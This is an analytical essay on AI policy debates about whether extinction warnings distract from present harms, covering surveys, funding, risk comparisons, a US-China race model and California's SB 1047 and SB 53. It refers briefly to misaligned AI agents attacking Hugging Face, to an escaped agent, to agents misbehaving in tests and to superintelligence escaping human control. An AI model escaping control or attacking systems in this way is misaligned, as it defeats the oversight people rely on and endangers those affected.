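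AI executives are prominent in AI policy, but tobacco and energy executives were prominent in policy on their own industries without any talk of extinction. Those industries usually played down the dangers of their products. A later AlgorithmWatch article, *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026), uses the tobacco comparison for the opposite purpose. It argues that AI companies hide behind a flood of possible future risks instead of sowing doubt.

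Swoboda and colleagues find limited evidence that companies steer discussion towards the future. Google took an image generator offline in February 2024 after it produced biased and historically inaccurate pictures, and its chief executive called the results "unacceptable". In the same year, OpenAI whistleblowers alleged that the company had used restrictive agreements to stop employees from warning regulators. If the allegation is true, OpenAI wanted less discussion of risk in general.

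The politicians in their examples did not neglect present harms either. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed several bills on deepfakes and other fake content but vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models. One of his objections was that it overlooked smaller, specialised models. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI covered bias, disinformation, fraud and job losses.

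Swoboda and colleagues conclude that the distraction argument is largely unsupported. One of them works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, but their examples are easy to check. Their case is weaker on causation. They often find no evidence that talk of existential risk had an effect, but few people have looked for any.

The Newsom example is also less reassuring than it seems. His veto shows that he wasn't preoccupied with catastrophe, but California's legislature had already spent time on the bill.

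Swoboda and colleagues argue that one cause can sometimes gain attention without another losing it. This is plausible for newspapers, which can print more articles about AI, but less plausible for a committee with ten days of hearings before an election. If the committee spends four days on superintelligence, it has six left for everything else. Even then, present harms lose time only if the committee would otherwise have spent those four days on them and not on, say, farm subsidies. A foundation with a fixed research budget also has to choose, but a donor who gives to AI research only because of the fear of extinction adds to the total.

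They concede there may be some trade-offs. Removing bias and abuse from training data might do nothing to prevent an existential disaster, so a company with one small safety team may have to choose which problem to work on.

### An experiment with headlines

The best evidence about the public comes from three online experiments that Hoes and Gilardi, two political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran between February and June 2024. They describe the experiments in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). The 10,800 participants were 9,300 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and nobody took part twice. Hoes and Gilardi preregistered the experiments, recording their hypotheses and methods in advance.

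The University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* describes an experiment in which participants read five headlines with short introductions, except for a control group that read none. One group read only about existential threats, another about present dangers such as discrimination and misinformation, and a third about AI's benefits. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ between groups in subject but not in tone.

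Hoes and Gilardi then asked what AI was capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were within ten years, and how great their impact would be. Not every experiment included every question. The table shows how the existential headlines changed the ratings. The adjusted P-value is roughly the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the headlines had no effect, corrected for the number of tests. Researchers usually look for a value below 0.05.

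| What participants rated | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
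| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made people somewhat more worried about catastrophe. The largest increase was 0.28 points, or 7% of the scale's range. The headlines didn't make people think AI was less capable of immediate harm, and in the first experiment they made people think it was more capable of it.

Only one result favours the distraction argument. In the second experiment, people who had read about existential threats thought the impact of immediate harms would be 0.42 points lower, a difference that narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The third experiment had more participants and found no such fall. Hoes and Gilardi report no consistent evidence of distraction, a more careful claim than their article's title.

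Participants in every group of the third experiment thought AI more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so. They rated the impact of both about equally, although an existential disaster would by definition be far worse than a wave of misinformation, so the scale evidently doesn't show how people would trade one harm against the other.

The trade-off matters for policy because a minister has limited time, but a participant can rate both risks eight out of ten without choosing between them. The first two experiments also asked for a ranking by impact, which is closer to a real choice, but Hoes and Gilardi tested the distraction hypothesis on the separate ratings. Five headlines are also a poor substitute for months of news coverage. And the participants came from an online survey panel, so their answers don't show what legislators or foundations do.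 *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, notes the same limit. It contrasts the experiments with the work of Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential agendas for governing AI have made documented harms less visible.

Arvind Narayanan once accepted the distraction argument. When Hoes and Gilardi's results came out, he wrote that he had been wrong and had changed his mind more than a year earlier. He had also seen no sign that warnings of catastrophe weakened the groups that campaign on present harms. He wrote that since Biden's executive order, those groups and AI safety campaigners had often benefited from each other, although they were generally unwilling to work together.

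### What legislators, funders and journalists did

Erich Grunewald collected some of the first evidence about institutions in late 2023, and Swoboda and colleagues rely on it. He worked in AI governance and acknowledged that he was closer to the people who fear existential risk. Besides the executive order, he pointed to bills introduced in Congress that year on deepfakes, privacy, workers' rights and election interference. The Bletchley summit was an exception, because three of its four roundtables on risk dealt with subjects related to existential risk. Grunewald counted this as weak evidence of distraction, since an international meeting has good reason to discuss global dangers.

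Funding had not stopped either. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which Buolamwini founded, $1.33 million over three years. Ford's 2021 grant had been $570,000 over five years, so the annual amount almost quadrupled. That November, ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for work on present harms. Google searches for prominent critics and their organisations mostly held steady or rose. When Grunewald tried to isolate the effect of interest in existential risk, he usually couldn't distinguish it from zero. The exceptions were copyright, which seemed to lose some interest, and the Algorithmic Justice League, which seemed to gain some. He called each piece of evidence weak. Foundations can take months to decide on a grant, so a slower decline in funding would not have shown up yet.

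Later studies are broader. In *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) analysed 16,312 English-language news articles that described harm from AI, published in 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024. About half mentioned risks to society, such as job losses and political deception, and a third mentioned legal problems and violations of rights. Only 7% mentioned existential risks. A language model sorted the harms and put about 15% of those in a test sample in a plainly wrong category, but errors at that rate would not eliminate so large a difference.

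Environmental damage appeared in fewer than 2% of the articles, far fewer than existential risk did. Critics who worry about data centres' electricity and water use therefore have a stronger case that their concern is neglected than those who worry about jobs or bias, but the figures don't show that talk of extinction caused the neglect.

American state governments seem even less preoccupied with catastrophe. Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating AI*, examined the reports of all 18 state AI committees that had published one. Discrimination came up in 61% of them and privacy in 44%. About three of the 18 mentioned cyberattacks, weapons or mass harm. None mentioned AI pursuing its own goals, a risk that appears in 48% of the academic papers used for comparison.

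The same reports suggest that enthusiasm about AI draws more attention from present harms than fear does. They discussed AI's benefits in more depth than its risks, and they mentioned no risks when discussing farming. The reports also bear on the claim about executives. Of the 35 outside participants who informed New Jersey's committee, 19 came from industry, yet the committee's report did not discuss rogue AI, so companies can evidently get a hearing without the subject of extinction.

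*Meeting the Coming Wave* (2026), a study of debates on AI and work in 33 parliaments, offers mixed evidence on Mollick's worry about jobs. Lost jobs and incomes made up 53% of what members said about threats, but when members discussed regulation and restriction, the leading topic was protection for copyright, creative work and the media. The study covers only debates about work, so it can't show how much time members spent discussing catastrophe.

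AI safety and AI ethics researchers mostly work in separate communities. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) analysed 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, and found that more than 80% of collaborations stayed within either safety or ethics. This doesn't show that safety took money from ethics. AlgorithmWatch's figure of $336 million doesn't show it either, because nobody knows whether Open Philanthropy would otherwise have spent the money on ethics or on something unrelated, such as malaria nets.

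Recent American politics offers another rough test. If present harms and existential risk competed for a fixed amount of attention, present harms should have gained when Washington lost interest in existential risk. After the 2024 election, the Trump administration began to dismantle Biden's AI policies, which had covered both. It then proposed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, which Congress rejected, as Migineishvili and colleagues recount. The change of government explains why both causes lost ground better than any link between them does, but their shared decline is hard to reconcile with the idea that one simply gains when the other loses.

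All of this evidence predates the warnings of September 2026, which received far more coverage than earlier ones. As recently as November 2025, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues complained in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, a paper on mobilising the public, that messages about extinction had not produced lasting engagement. Mollick may therefore be right about the autumn when he spoke, even if the argument was mostly wrong in 2023.

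### Present harms first

A government could put present harms first even if it decided that the warnings have not distracted anyone. Brookings took this position in July 2025 because resources were increasingly limited, and it welcomed the Paris summit's turn away from existential risk for the same reason.

The case depends on how far off dangerous AI is. Brookings thought that only a generally intelligent system could threaten humanity, and that such a system was a long way off. It cited a survey in which 76% of 475 AI researchers considered it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current methods would produce general intelligence. If so, there would be plenty of time to work on aligning superintelligence, and research on the smaller failures of today's models might provide useful clues.

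But the survey covered whether current methods would be enough, not when researchers might find better ones. The commentary also said there was "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents were close to doing AI research even as well as an ordinary human technician. A year later, in a test by Kirgis and colleagues, agents did all the engineering but showed poor research judgement. This result makes it riskier to assume that there is plenty of time, though it doesn't prove that general intelligence is near.

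The point about limited resources is still sound. But Brookings doesn't say which present harms are more urgent or how large they are, so a minister couldn't use its argument to decide how to divide a budget. That would require estimating what another million dollars would achieve in each area. For a similar reason, Grunewald came to think the quarrel about distraction was unimportant. He argued that if people agreed about the size of the risks, they would no longer disagree about whether one distracted from another.

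### Can present harms add up to a catastrophe?

Another reply is that present harms and existential risk are not separate problems. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes decisive from accumulative existential risk. A decisive disaster is a sudden event, such as a takeover by a superintelligence. In an accumulative one, many smaller harms weaken society until it collapses from a shock it could once have survived. On this view, reducing disinformation may also help prevent catastrophe. Brauner and Chan likewise argued in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* (2023) that dealing with AI's current problems could help prevent extinction.

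Loi and colleagues describe how human rights violations could lead to collapse by eroding democracy, which makes countries fail to cooperate and leaves them unable to deal with threats to their existence. They consider this route about as plausible as misalignment, and suspect that people who study existential risk neglect it because long chains of causes are hard to model.

Longer chains of events are also less likely to be completed. If each of the three steps had a hypothetical 30% chance of following from the one before, the chance that all three would follow would be 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or about 3%. A catastrophe with that probability could still be worth preventing, but many present harms, such as biased decisions that seriously hurt individuals, will not lead to one.

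Critics can answer that present harms still aren't equally important under the idea of accumulative risk, because their importance depends on how much they contribute to a distant disaster. A system that unfairly rejects a woman's job application wrongs her whether or not society later collapses. Loi and colleagues accept that work on present risks and work on long-term risks could in theory support each other, but say this "breaks down" when people treat existential risks as categorically more important because of all the future generations at stake.

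This is a strong objection to that way of counting, but many people who fear AI don't count that way. A disaster that killed hundreds of millions of living people would justify a good deal of spending to prevent it, even if future generations counted for nothing. Governments can also treat protection from discrimination as a right that no forecast overrides, and compare costs and benefits only among policies that respect it. They would still have to pay the inspectors who enforce that right, probably from the same budget as the people who test frontier models.

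## Are other risks and goals more urgent?

A minister could accept that AI might cause a catastrophe and still prefer to spend her budget on vaccines or flood defences. Climate change, pandemics and nuclear war all compete with AI risk for money and attention. Some governments put economic growth or a lead over China ahead of reducing any of these risks, and others would rather wait until they know more.

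### Five ways to rank the risks

AI can rank first or last among these risks, depending on whether one compares them by likelihood, severity, how soon a disaster might come, how much an extra dollar would achieve, or how much governments and donors already spend.

Climate change is the most certain of the four because it is already doing harm, though how bad it will get is still an open question. The long record of past pandemics helps researchers estimate how often they occur. Gavi's *Halving premature deaths by 2050 is within reach, says Lancet study* reports a 23% chance of a pandemic on the scale of COVID-19, with more than 25 million deaths, in the next ten years and a 48% chance in the next 25. Both figures correspond to a constant annual chance of about 2.6%.

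The available figures for AI catastrophes and nuclear war between great powers are judgements. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament asked about extinction and also about catastrophe, which it defined as the death of at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period.

| Median estimate by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts in that field |
|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe | 2.1% | 12% |
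| Nuclear catastrophe | 4% | 8% |
| Extinction through AI | 0.38% | 3% |
| Extinction through nuclear war | 0.074% | 0.55% |

The superforecasters thought a nuclear catastrophe was about twice as likely as an AI catastrophe, but that AI was five times as likely as nuclear war to cause extinction. The experts' estimates were higher for AI in both cases, but AI experts estimated the AI risks and nuclear experts the nuclear ones, so the difference may only mean that AI experts are more pessimistic.

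The severity of different harms is easier to compare in a single unit. In October 2026, a 35-member commission in the medical journal The Lancet estimated how many years of healthy life people could lose to each of 17 threats by 2100. According to CNN's *Researchers warn of 17 global threats to health and humanity by 2100*, the commission thought only nuclear conflict and the malicious use of AI could cause extinction. It estimated that malicious AI could take about 10.4 billion healthy years, roughly the same as natural pandemics or obesity.

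The 10.4 billion figure cannot be the toll of the worst case, because 8 billion people each losing 40 years of healthy life would lose 320 billion years in total. The figure presumably allows for the low probability of such a disaster, and the forecasters the commission consulted disagreed widely about that probability. The obesity figure rests on much better data, although the two numbers look equally solid side by side. The AI estimate is also for malicious use, so it is a poor guide to the harm from loss of control.

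Multiplying likelihood by severity does not settle the ranking either. A 2.6% yearly chance of a pandemic that kills 25 million people gives 650,000 expected deaths a year. If the risk of extinction through AI is spread evenly over the years to 2100, the superforecasters' estimate gives about 390,000 expected deaths a year, fewer than for pandemics, while the AI experts' estimate gives about 3 million, far more than for pandemics. This comparison leaves out AI disasters that some people survive and pandemics worse than COVID-19.

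The ranking of risks changes again when people ask how soon a disaster might come. For its 2026 *Global Risk Report*, the United Nations asked about 1,300 people from governments, business, universities and civil society to rate 28 risks. allAfrica's *World Fears Major War More Than Any Other Global Risk* (2026) reports that 36% thought a large-scale war could affect a significant share of humanity within a year, and 76% within seven years. But they rated inaction on climate change as the most important risk overall. They considered international institutions least prepared for technological threats, so a minister who wanted to fill the biggest gap in preparation might start with AI.

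Pandemics fell out of the top ten in every region, although an Ebola outbreak was under way in Africa later that year. Respondents may have had good reasons to worry more about war, but viruses had not become less dangerous since 2024. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN survey shows rising fears of major war* (2026) noted the report's warning that its rankings "measure perceptions of risk". Respondents answered between February and April, before the Hugging Face attack, and AI risks had already entered the top ten in Europe and North America.

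A government cannot tell from any of this what another dollar would achieve. The Lancet commission also estimated that holding warming to about 1.8°C instead of 4.4°C would save 1.89 billion healthy years, according to UNN's *AI and nuclear conflict named as threats to human extinction by 2100* (2026). The 10.4 billion for AI is the number of healthy years that might be lost to malicious AI, whereas the climate figure is the number that a particular improvement in policy might save. The gap between them therefore doesn't mean that AI deserves five times as much money. A fair comparison would need the cost of each policy and the share of the risk it removes, and no tested estimate of that share exists for AI.

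Climate change receives far more money than the other risks. The Climate Policy Initiative, a research group, estimated that the world spent about $1.9 trillion on cutting emissions and adapting to warming in 2023. The World Health Organization and the World Bank estimated in 2022 that preparing for pandemics would cost about $31 billion a year, about a third of which would need to be new international funding. The International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons estimated that the nine nuclear-armed states spent about $100 billion on their arsenals in 2024. Whether that counts as spending on safety depends on one's view of deterrence.

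There is no agreed total for spending on AI safety, partly because companies do not separate it from ordinary product work. The known sums are small. The British government's AI taskforce, which became its AI Safety Institute, started with £100 million. Open Philanthropy's $336 million, spread over several years, is less than 0.02% of one year's climate finance. Worldwide spending on AI will probably exceed $2 trillion in 2026, according to GZERO Media's *AI becomes a top global concern*.

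Effective altruists often argue that a neglected problem should get the next dollar of funding, because the first researchers in a field pick the easiest and most useful work. This is a good reason to look at AI safety, but it isn't enough on its own, because a field can be neglected when nobody knows how to make progress in it. Andrew Ng made a similar point about evil AI in 2015, though he would have more to work on now that AI agents misbehave in tests.

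### What the public ranks first

In 2023 the research organisation Rethink Priorities found that 59% of Americans agreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction, while 26% disagreed. It then asked a new sample whether they agreed and why. In that sample 31%, roughly 330 people, disagreed, and *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* sorts their reasons. The most common, which 36% of them gave, was that other problems mattered more. About 23% denied that AI would cause extinction, and 22% said it was not a threat yet.

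Many objectors reacted to the statement's comparison with pandemics and nuclear war. One wrote, "It's not nuclear war bad." Others brought up climate change, which the statement doesn't mention. Among younger objectors, 43% put other problems first, compared with 28% of older ones.

The objection is less common than the 36% suggests, since 36% of 31% is only about 11% of everyone in the survey. People who raise it also don't necessarily oppose action on AI. Some seem to have read "alongside" as "equal to", and a person who thinks AI is less dangerous than nuclear war may still want the government to regulate it. Rethink Priorities raises this possibility but did not ask the objectors which measures they would support.

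Fear had grown by September 2026, but the pollsters who measured it mostly did not ask people to choose between AI and anything else. Public First surveyed 2,064 American adults online for Politico, and the headline result was that 63% think AI could destroy humanity. Blaze Media's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026) reports that 17% thought this almost certain, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. The 63% therefore includes both people who expect extinction and people who only don't rule it out. The poll ran from 13 to 15 September, starting the day after Amodei's call for a slowdown, so it may have caught a peak in public alarm.

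In the same poll, 48% wanted to pause AI development and 31% wanted it to continue. Two weeks later, the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) offered four options instead. Only 30% said that companies should stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, while 47% said they should slow down. Some people who support a pause would probably support anything slower than the present pace. Quinnipiac also asked what people feared more, and 52% chose humans using AI to do harm, while 33% chose AI agents acting by themselves.

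Polls that make people rank their concerns give a very different impression. In a survey of 3,008 registered American voters in May and June 2026, 27% said that AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, but only 6% named AI as one of their two top issues. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports that 25% said extinction was likely but did not name AI as a top issue. That leaves about 2% who did both, or roughly one in 14 of those who thought extinction likely. Allowing for rounding, voters who thought extinction likely were hardly more likely than others to name AI as a top issue.

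One explanation is that they didn't mean it. Answering a pollster has no consequences, and "likely" may express unease more than a forecast. Another is that voters rank issues by what affects them now and what they think politicians can fix. Jain expects opinion to move quickly once a danger becomes real, and compares the issue with abortion. Before the Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade*, polls gave little sign of how badly the ruling would hurt Republicans.

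Outside the United States, AI can rank high among public concerns. Public First asked more than 18,000 people in 15 countries about their main concerns for the next five years, and just over a third included AI development, more than chose immigration or energy security. The difference from the 6% among American voters has more to do with the question than with nationality, because the Americans could name only two issues and weren't asked to think five years ahead. Some people in the international survey were also worried about their jobs rather than about catastrophe. Polls can therefore support either answer to whether the public regards AI risk as a priority.

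### Growth and the race with China

Some opponents think a competing goal, staying ahead of China, is more urgent than AI safety. Trump has resisted a slowdown because he thinks it would give China an advantage. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, told the Financial Times in November 2025 that China was going to win the AI race. He blamed Western cynicism about AI and the prospect of 50 different sets of state rules, and contrasted them with China's cheap energy. He later softened this, saying China was "nanoseconds" behind America. Huang has a financial interest in the race because Nvidia sells AI chips, but that doesn't make him wrong about regulation.

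The argument has a humanitarian side as well as a commercial one. If AI will help to cure diseases, delaying it will cause deaths. Cancer kills about 10 million people a year. If AI would eventually halve that number, each year of delay would lead to 5 million more deaths, an enormous loss to accept for a precaution against something that may never happen.

Bengio accepts that the benefits could be that large, but argues that a rational decision has to weigh the risks too. He thinks a medical advance that doubled life expectancy would not be worth a serious risk that everyone would die, so he would rather have the cure for cancer a little later. The arithmetic partly supports him. Five million people are about 0.06% of a world population of 8 billion, so a year's delay would save more lives than it lost if it lowered the risk of extinction by more than 0.06 percentage points. But if companies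 did nothing useful during the delay, those 5 million people would die for no benefit. Most proposed rules would also delay AI by far less than a year, if at all, because a company can publish a safety plan while it goes on training its models.

Competition with China is the harder part of the objection. Bengio calls it a tragic dilemma, because he thinks democracies protect human rights much better than autocracies do, and autocratic governments already use AI for surveillance and propaganda. He replies that a superintelligence out of human control would not respect borders, so it would not matter which political system had built it. He adds that the Chinese government fears American AI for much the same reasons, and that a country can fund research on safety and capability at the same time.

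This is a strong argument for an agreement, but a weaker one for slowing down alone. A small model with invented scores shows why. Suppose that winning the race is worth 10 points to a country and losing it −10, that a tie between two racers is worth 0, and that slower, shared progress is worth 5 to each. A disaster costs everyone a further 100 points. Its probability is zero if both countries hold back, 10% if one races and 15% if both do. A country can then expect these scores:

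| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Hold back** | 5 | −20 |
| **Race** | 0 | −15 |

A country does better to hold back if its rival does, but to race if its rival races, because a country that holds back alone loses the lead and still faces most of the danger. Both countries prefer mutual restraint to everything else, so each needs only a good reason to trust the other. But if the chance of disaster is 2% with one racer and 3% with two, a country does better by racing whatever its rival does (8 against 5 if the rival holds back, −3 against −12 if it races). An agreement would then need penalties as well as trust. Much of the disagreement about China is therefore about how dangerous AI is. Trump thinks the danger is a hoax, so he has no reason to believe that nobody would win a race.

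The reply also works only for the risk of losing control of AI. Most of the misuse people fear would still leave a winner, and a modest lead in AI-assisted hacking could be valuable to a country at war without threatening that country.

Rival countries have sometimes agreed on limits. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. That was an easy promise to make, since neither country wanted to hand the decision to a machine. A limit on training the most powerful models would require both to give something up. Bengio points to the Baruch Plan of 1946 as a useful case for understanding how such proposals fail. Under that plan, the United States offered to share nuclear research with the Soviet Union under international control. The two countries did later limit their arsenals, but only after each had built thousands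 of weapons.

Bengio names two conditions for a treaty: a common interest and a way to verify that everyone complies. Verification is difficult for software, which a government can easily copy, alter or hide. The advanced chips that train large models are easier to track because very few companies can make them, and engineers have proposed chips that would run only code both sides had approved. Controls on chips could fail if someone found a way to train powerful models with much less computing power. They would also do little good if thieves could copy a finished model, because running a model takes far fewer chips than training it. Poorer countries would have to join eventually, and he thinks they would do so only in return for a share of the benefits.

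American and Chinese diplomacy has not reached that stage. After a summit between Trump and Xi, the United States announced on 25 September 2026 that the two countries would set up a channel for AI incidents and hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", Axios reported, with another exchange due by November. China's statement the next day called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" instead. An incident channel is worth having after the events of July, because it could stop one side from mistaking an escaped agent for an attack, but it doesn't limit what either country builds.

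American voters seem to care less about the race with China than their president does. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports that about 8 in 10 adults call it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly fewer than half say that about competing with China. But respondents could call both important, and were not asked how much of a lead they would give up for more control. Quinnipiac University Poll came closer to measuring that trade-off, and found that 86% supported independent safety standards even if these slowed development.

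### Whether to wait for better evidence

The people who told Rethink Priorities that AI was "not yet" a threat mostly did not explain why this meant that governments could wait. The argument assumes that there will be enough warning before AI becomes dangerous and that governments can act within that time. Both assumptions are doubtful if laws and treaties are as slow as Bengio expects.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific review chaired by Bengio and backed by more than 30 governments, describes an "evidence dilemma". AI improves quickly, while evidence about its risks comes slowly and is hard to assess. A government that acts early may choose a rule that is ineffective or even harmful. If it waits for strong evidence, it may leave people exposed to harm that an earlier rule would have prevented.

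Whether a government should act now or wait depends on what the measure costs and whether the government can undo it. In an invented example, researchers will know in three years whether a certain danger is real, and for now there is a 10% chance that it is. If it is real, preparing now rather than waiting will avoid $50 billion of damage, so the expected saving from acting now is $5 billion. An inspection programme that costs $1 billion a year, and that the government can close after three years, would cost $3 billion and be worth starting. If the same programme tied the government to 30 years of payments, it would cost $30 billion, and the government should wait even though the danger is just as likely.

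This favours measures such as reporting duties, tests and protection for whistleblowers, which cost relatively little and produce the evidence that people are waiting for. Without them, regulators could know no more in three years than they do now, because much of what matters happens inside companies. Still, few measures are fully reversible. Agencies gain staff and supporters, and large firms may come to like rules that burden smaller competitors, so a law with an expiry date is safer than a promise to review it.

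Waiting also has irreversible effects. When a developer publishes a model's full parameters, anyone can keep a copy, and Bengio notes that the developer cannot repair that copy if someone later discovers a dangerous flaw. In 2024 he thought that open models probably still did more good than harm for safety. But if that changes, delaying a release would have been much easier for a government than recalling it.

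### California's two bills

California faced this choice twice, both times over a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener. The first, SB 1047, passed the legislature in August 2024. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and it aimed to prevent "critical harms" such as mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack. Developers would have had to write a safety plan before training, keep the ability to shut the model down, and hire outside auditors. The bill would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

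Hinton and Bengio supported the bill. After it was amended, Anthropic said its benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. OpenAI argued that such rules were a matter for the federal government and might drive talent out of the state. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, warned that the bill would hurt universities and small developers who build on open models, because companies would hesitate to publish a model if they could be held responsible for what others did with it.

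Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, and that the bill applied strict standards to large models even when they performed basic functions, without considering whether anyone used them in risky settings. He feared that it would give the public a false sense of security, and he wanted rules based on evidence of what AI systems could do. But he agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, so he was rejecting this bill more than early action.

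Newsom asked Li and other scholars for advice. Their June 2025 report recommended that the state first find out more, through public disclosure, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. Wiener's second bill, SB 53, followed much of this advice, and Newsom signed it exactly a year after the veto.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (law since 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Computing threshold | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than 10²⁶ operations |
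| Further limit | Training cost above $100 million | Main duties only for firms with annual revenue above $500 million |
| Safety plan | Write it and follow it | Publish it and follow it |
| Outside audit | Compulsory | Not compulsory |
| Ability to shut a model down | Compulsory | Not compulsory |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger |
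| Release of a dangerous model | Forbidden if the risk is unreasonable | Not forbidden |

The bill Newsom vetoed and the law he signed, SB 53, use the same computing threshold, so his objection about small models applies equally to both and cannot explain why he changed his mind. The objection makes more sense against strict duties. If lawmakers choose the wrong threshold for a disclosure rule, some companies publish documents that nobody needed, but the same mistake in a rule about releases could keep a harmless product off the market. SB 53 also requires a state department to recommend updates to its definitions every year, which makes the threshold easier to correct.

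SB 53 offers less protection than SB 1047 would have if the danger comes early. Under SB 53, the state can learn that a company is ignoring its own safety plan and fine it up to $1 million per violation, but it cannot order the company to hold back a model. Each fine is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for any company large enough to be subject to the law's main requirements. Supporters of SB 1047 can argue that California chose the less burdensome law because it assumed it would have time to pass a stricter one.

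## Who gains from the warnings, and does that count against them?

Some of the companies that California's SB 53 regulates have asked for stricter rules than the law contains. Businesses rarely do this, so many people suspect an ulterior motive. In September 2026 Vice President J. D. Vance called the companies' requests for regulation "a bit of a Trojan horse", according to an Associated Press report in Business Standard.

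### Advertising, capture and a funded movement

Some people suspect that the warnings are advertising. A company that says its product could end civilisation is also saying that the product is extremely powerful, and investors may care more about the power. The Los Angeles Times raised this possibility in 2023, and it came up again as Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* reports that Anthropic had confidentially submitted a draft filing to American regulators, the first formal step towards going public. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, the newsletter writer Alberto lists "a marketing ploy ahead of the IPO" as one reading of the company's latest warning, though he takes the warning at face value.

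Another charge is regulatory capture, in which companies shape a rule meant to restrain them so that it serves them instead. A safety rule can serve large companies simply by being expensive. Suppose every AI developer has to pay $5 million a year for an audit. That is 0.01% of revenue for a company that takes in $50 billion, but 10% for one that takes in $50 million. The large company may welcome the rule because it costs smaller competitors a much larger share of their revenue. In 2009, for example, Philip Morris, which makes Marlboro, supported a law that let the US Food and Drug Administration regulate cigarettes. Rival manufacturers opposed it, and critics called it the "Marlboro Monopoly Act" because its limits on advertising would make it hard for rivals to take customers from the market leader.

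David Sacks, who has advised Trump on AI, blames the alarm more on a well-funded movement than on a company. He calls the movement the "Doomer Industrial Complex" and says it includes former Biden officials, according to Basu (2026) in *I am the Hoax Buster*. In September Sacks and his podcast co-hosts suggested that the latest warnings were a coordinated "psyop", tied to the coming elections and to growing competition from open-source AI.

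Open Philanthropy has given $336 million for AI safety research. A foundation that fears AI will naturally pay researchers who already fear it, so its money can lead to more reports warning about AI without making anyone say something they don't believe. Ten reports with the same funder deserve less weight than ten independent ones, even if all the researchers are sincere.

People who dismiss the danger have interests too. Jensen Huang, who calls the risks overblown, sells chips to AI companies, which would buy them more slowly if they slowed AI development. Trump spent millions of dollars on shares in Nvidia, Microsoft, Oracle and other companies with AI projects, according to The New Republic's *Trump Tries to Push AI Conspiracy in Order to Protect His Agenda*, which draws on his 2026 financial disclosures. His political interest may be larger, because AI construction has accounted for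 much of the economic growth in his second term and a slowdown before the November elections would have been unwelcome.

### September 2026

The dispute began when Jacob Coxon resigned after three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, where he worked on pretraining, the first stage in building a language model. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic researcher quits over ‘out of control’ AI fears* quotes posts in which he wrote that neither company was "acting responsibly" and that the people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He added, "This is not a marketing stunt." By his account, many executives use milder words with the press than in private, which is the opposite of hype.

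Coxon had been at Anthropic for four months, and employees had to stay for six before they owned any of their shares. Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* reports that he therefore had nothing to gain from a higher valuation of the company. It also reports that he admitted he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat a competitor. That admission weakens his accusation, but he was worried about what the pressure to win would do later. Stanciuc's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet.

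On 12 September, a few days later, Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), which asked the industry to slow down. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that the attack on Hugging Face showed what misaligned agents might do once they were more capable. He proposed that companies give outside evaluators the same access as employees, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and that governments seek an agreement that includes authoritarian states. His company, Anthropic, committed to the first of these whatever its competitors did. Amodei did not propose to stop training models. He mentioned that people had accused Anthropic of hype, "doomerism" and regulatory capture.

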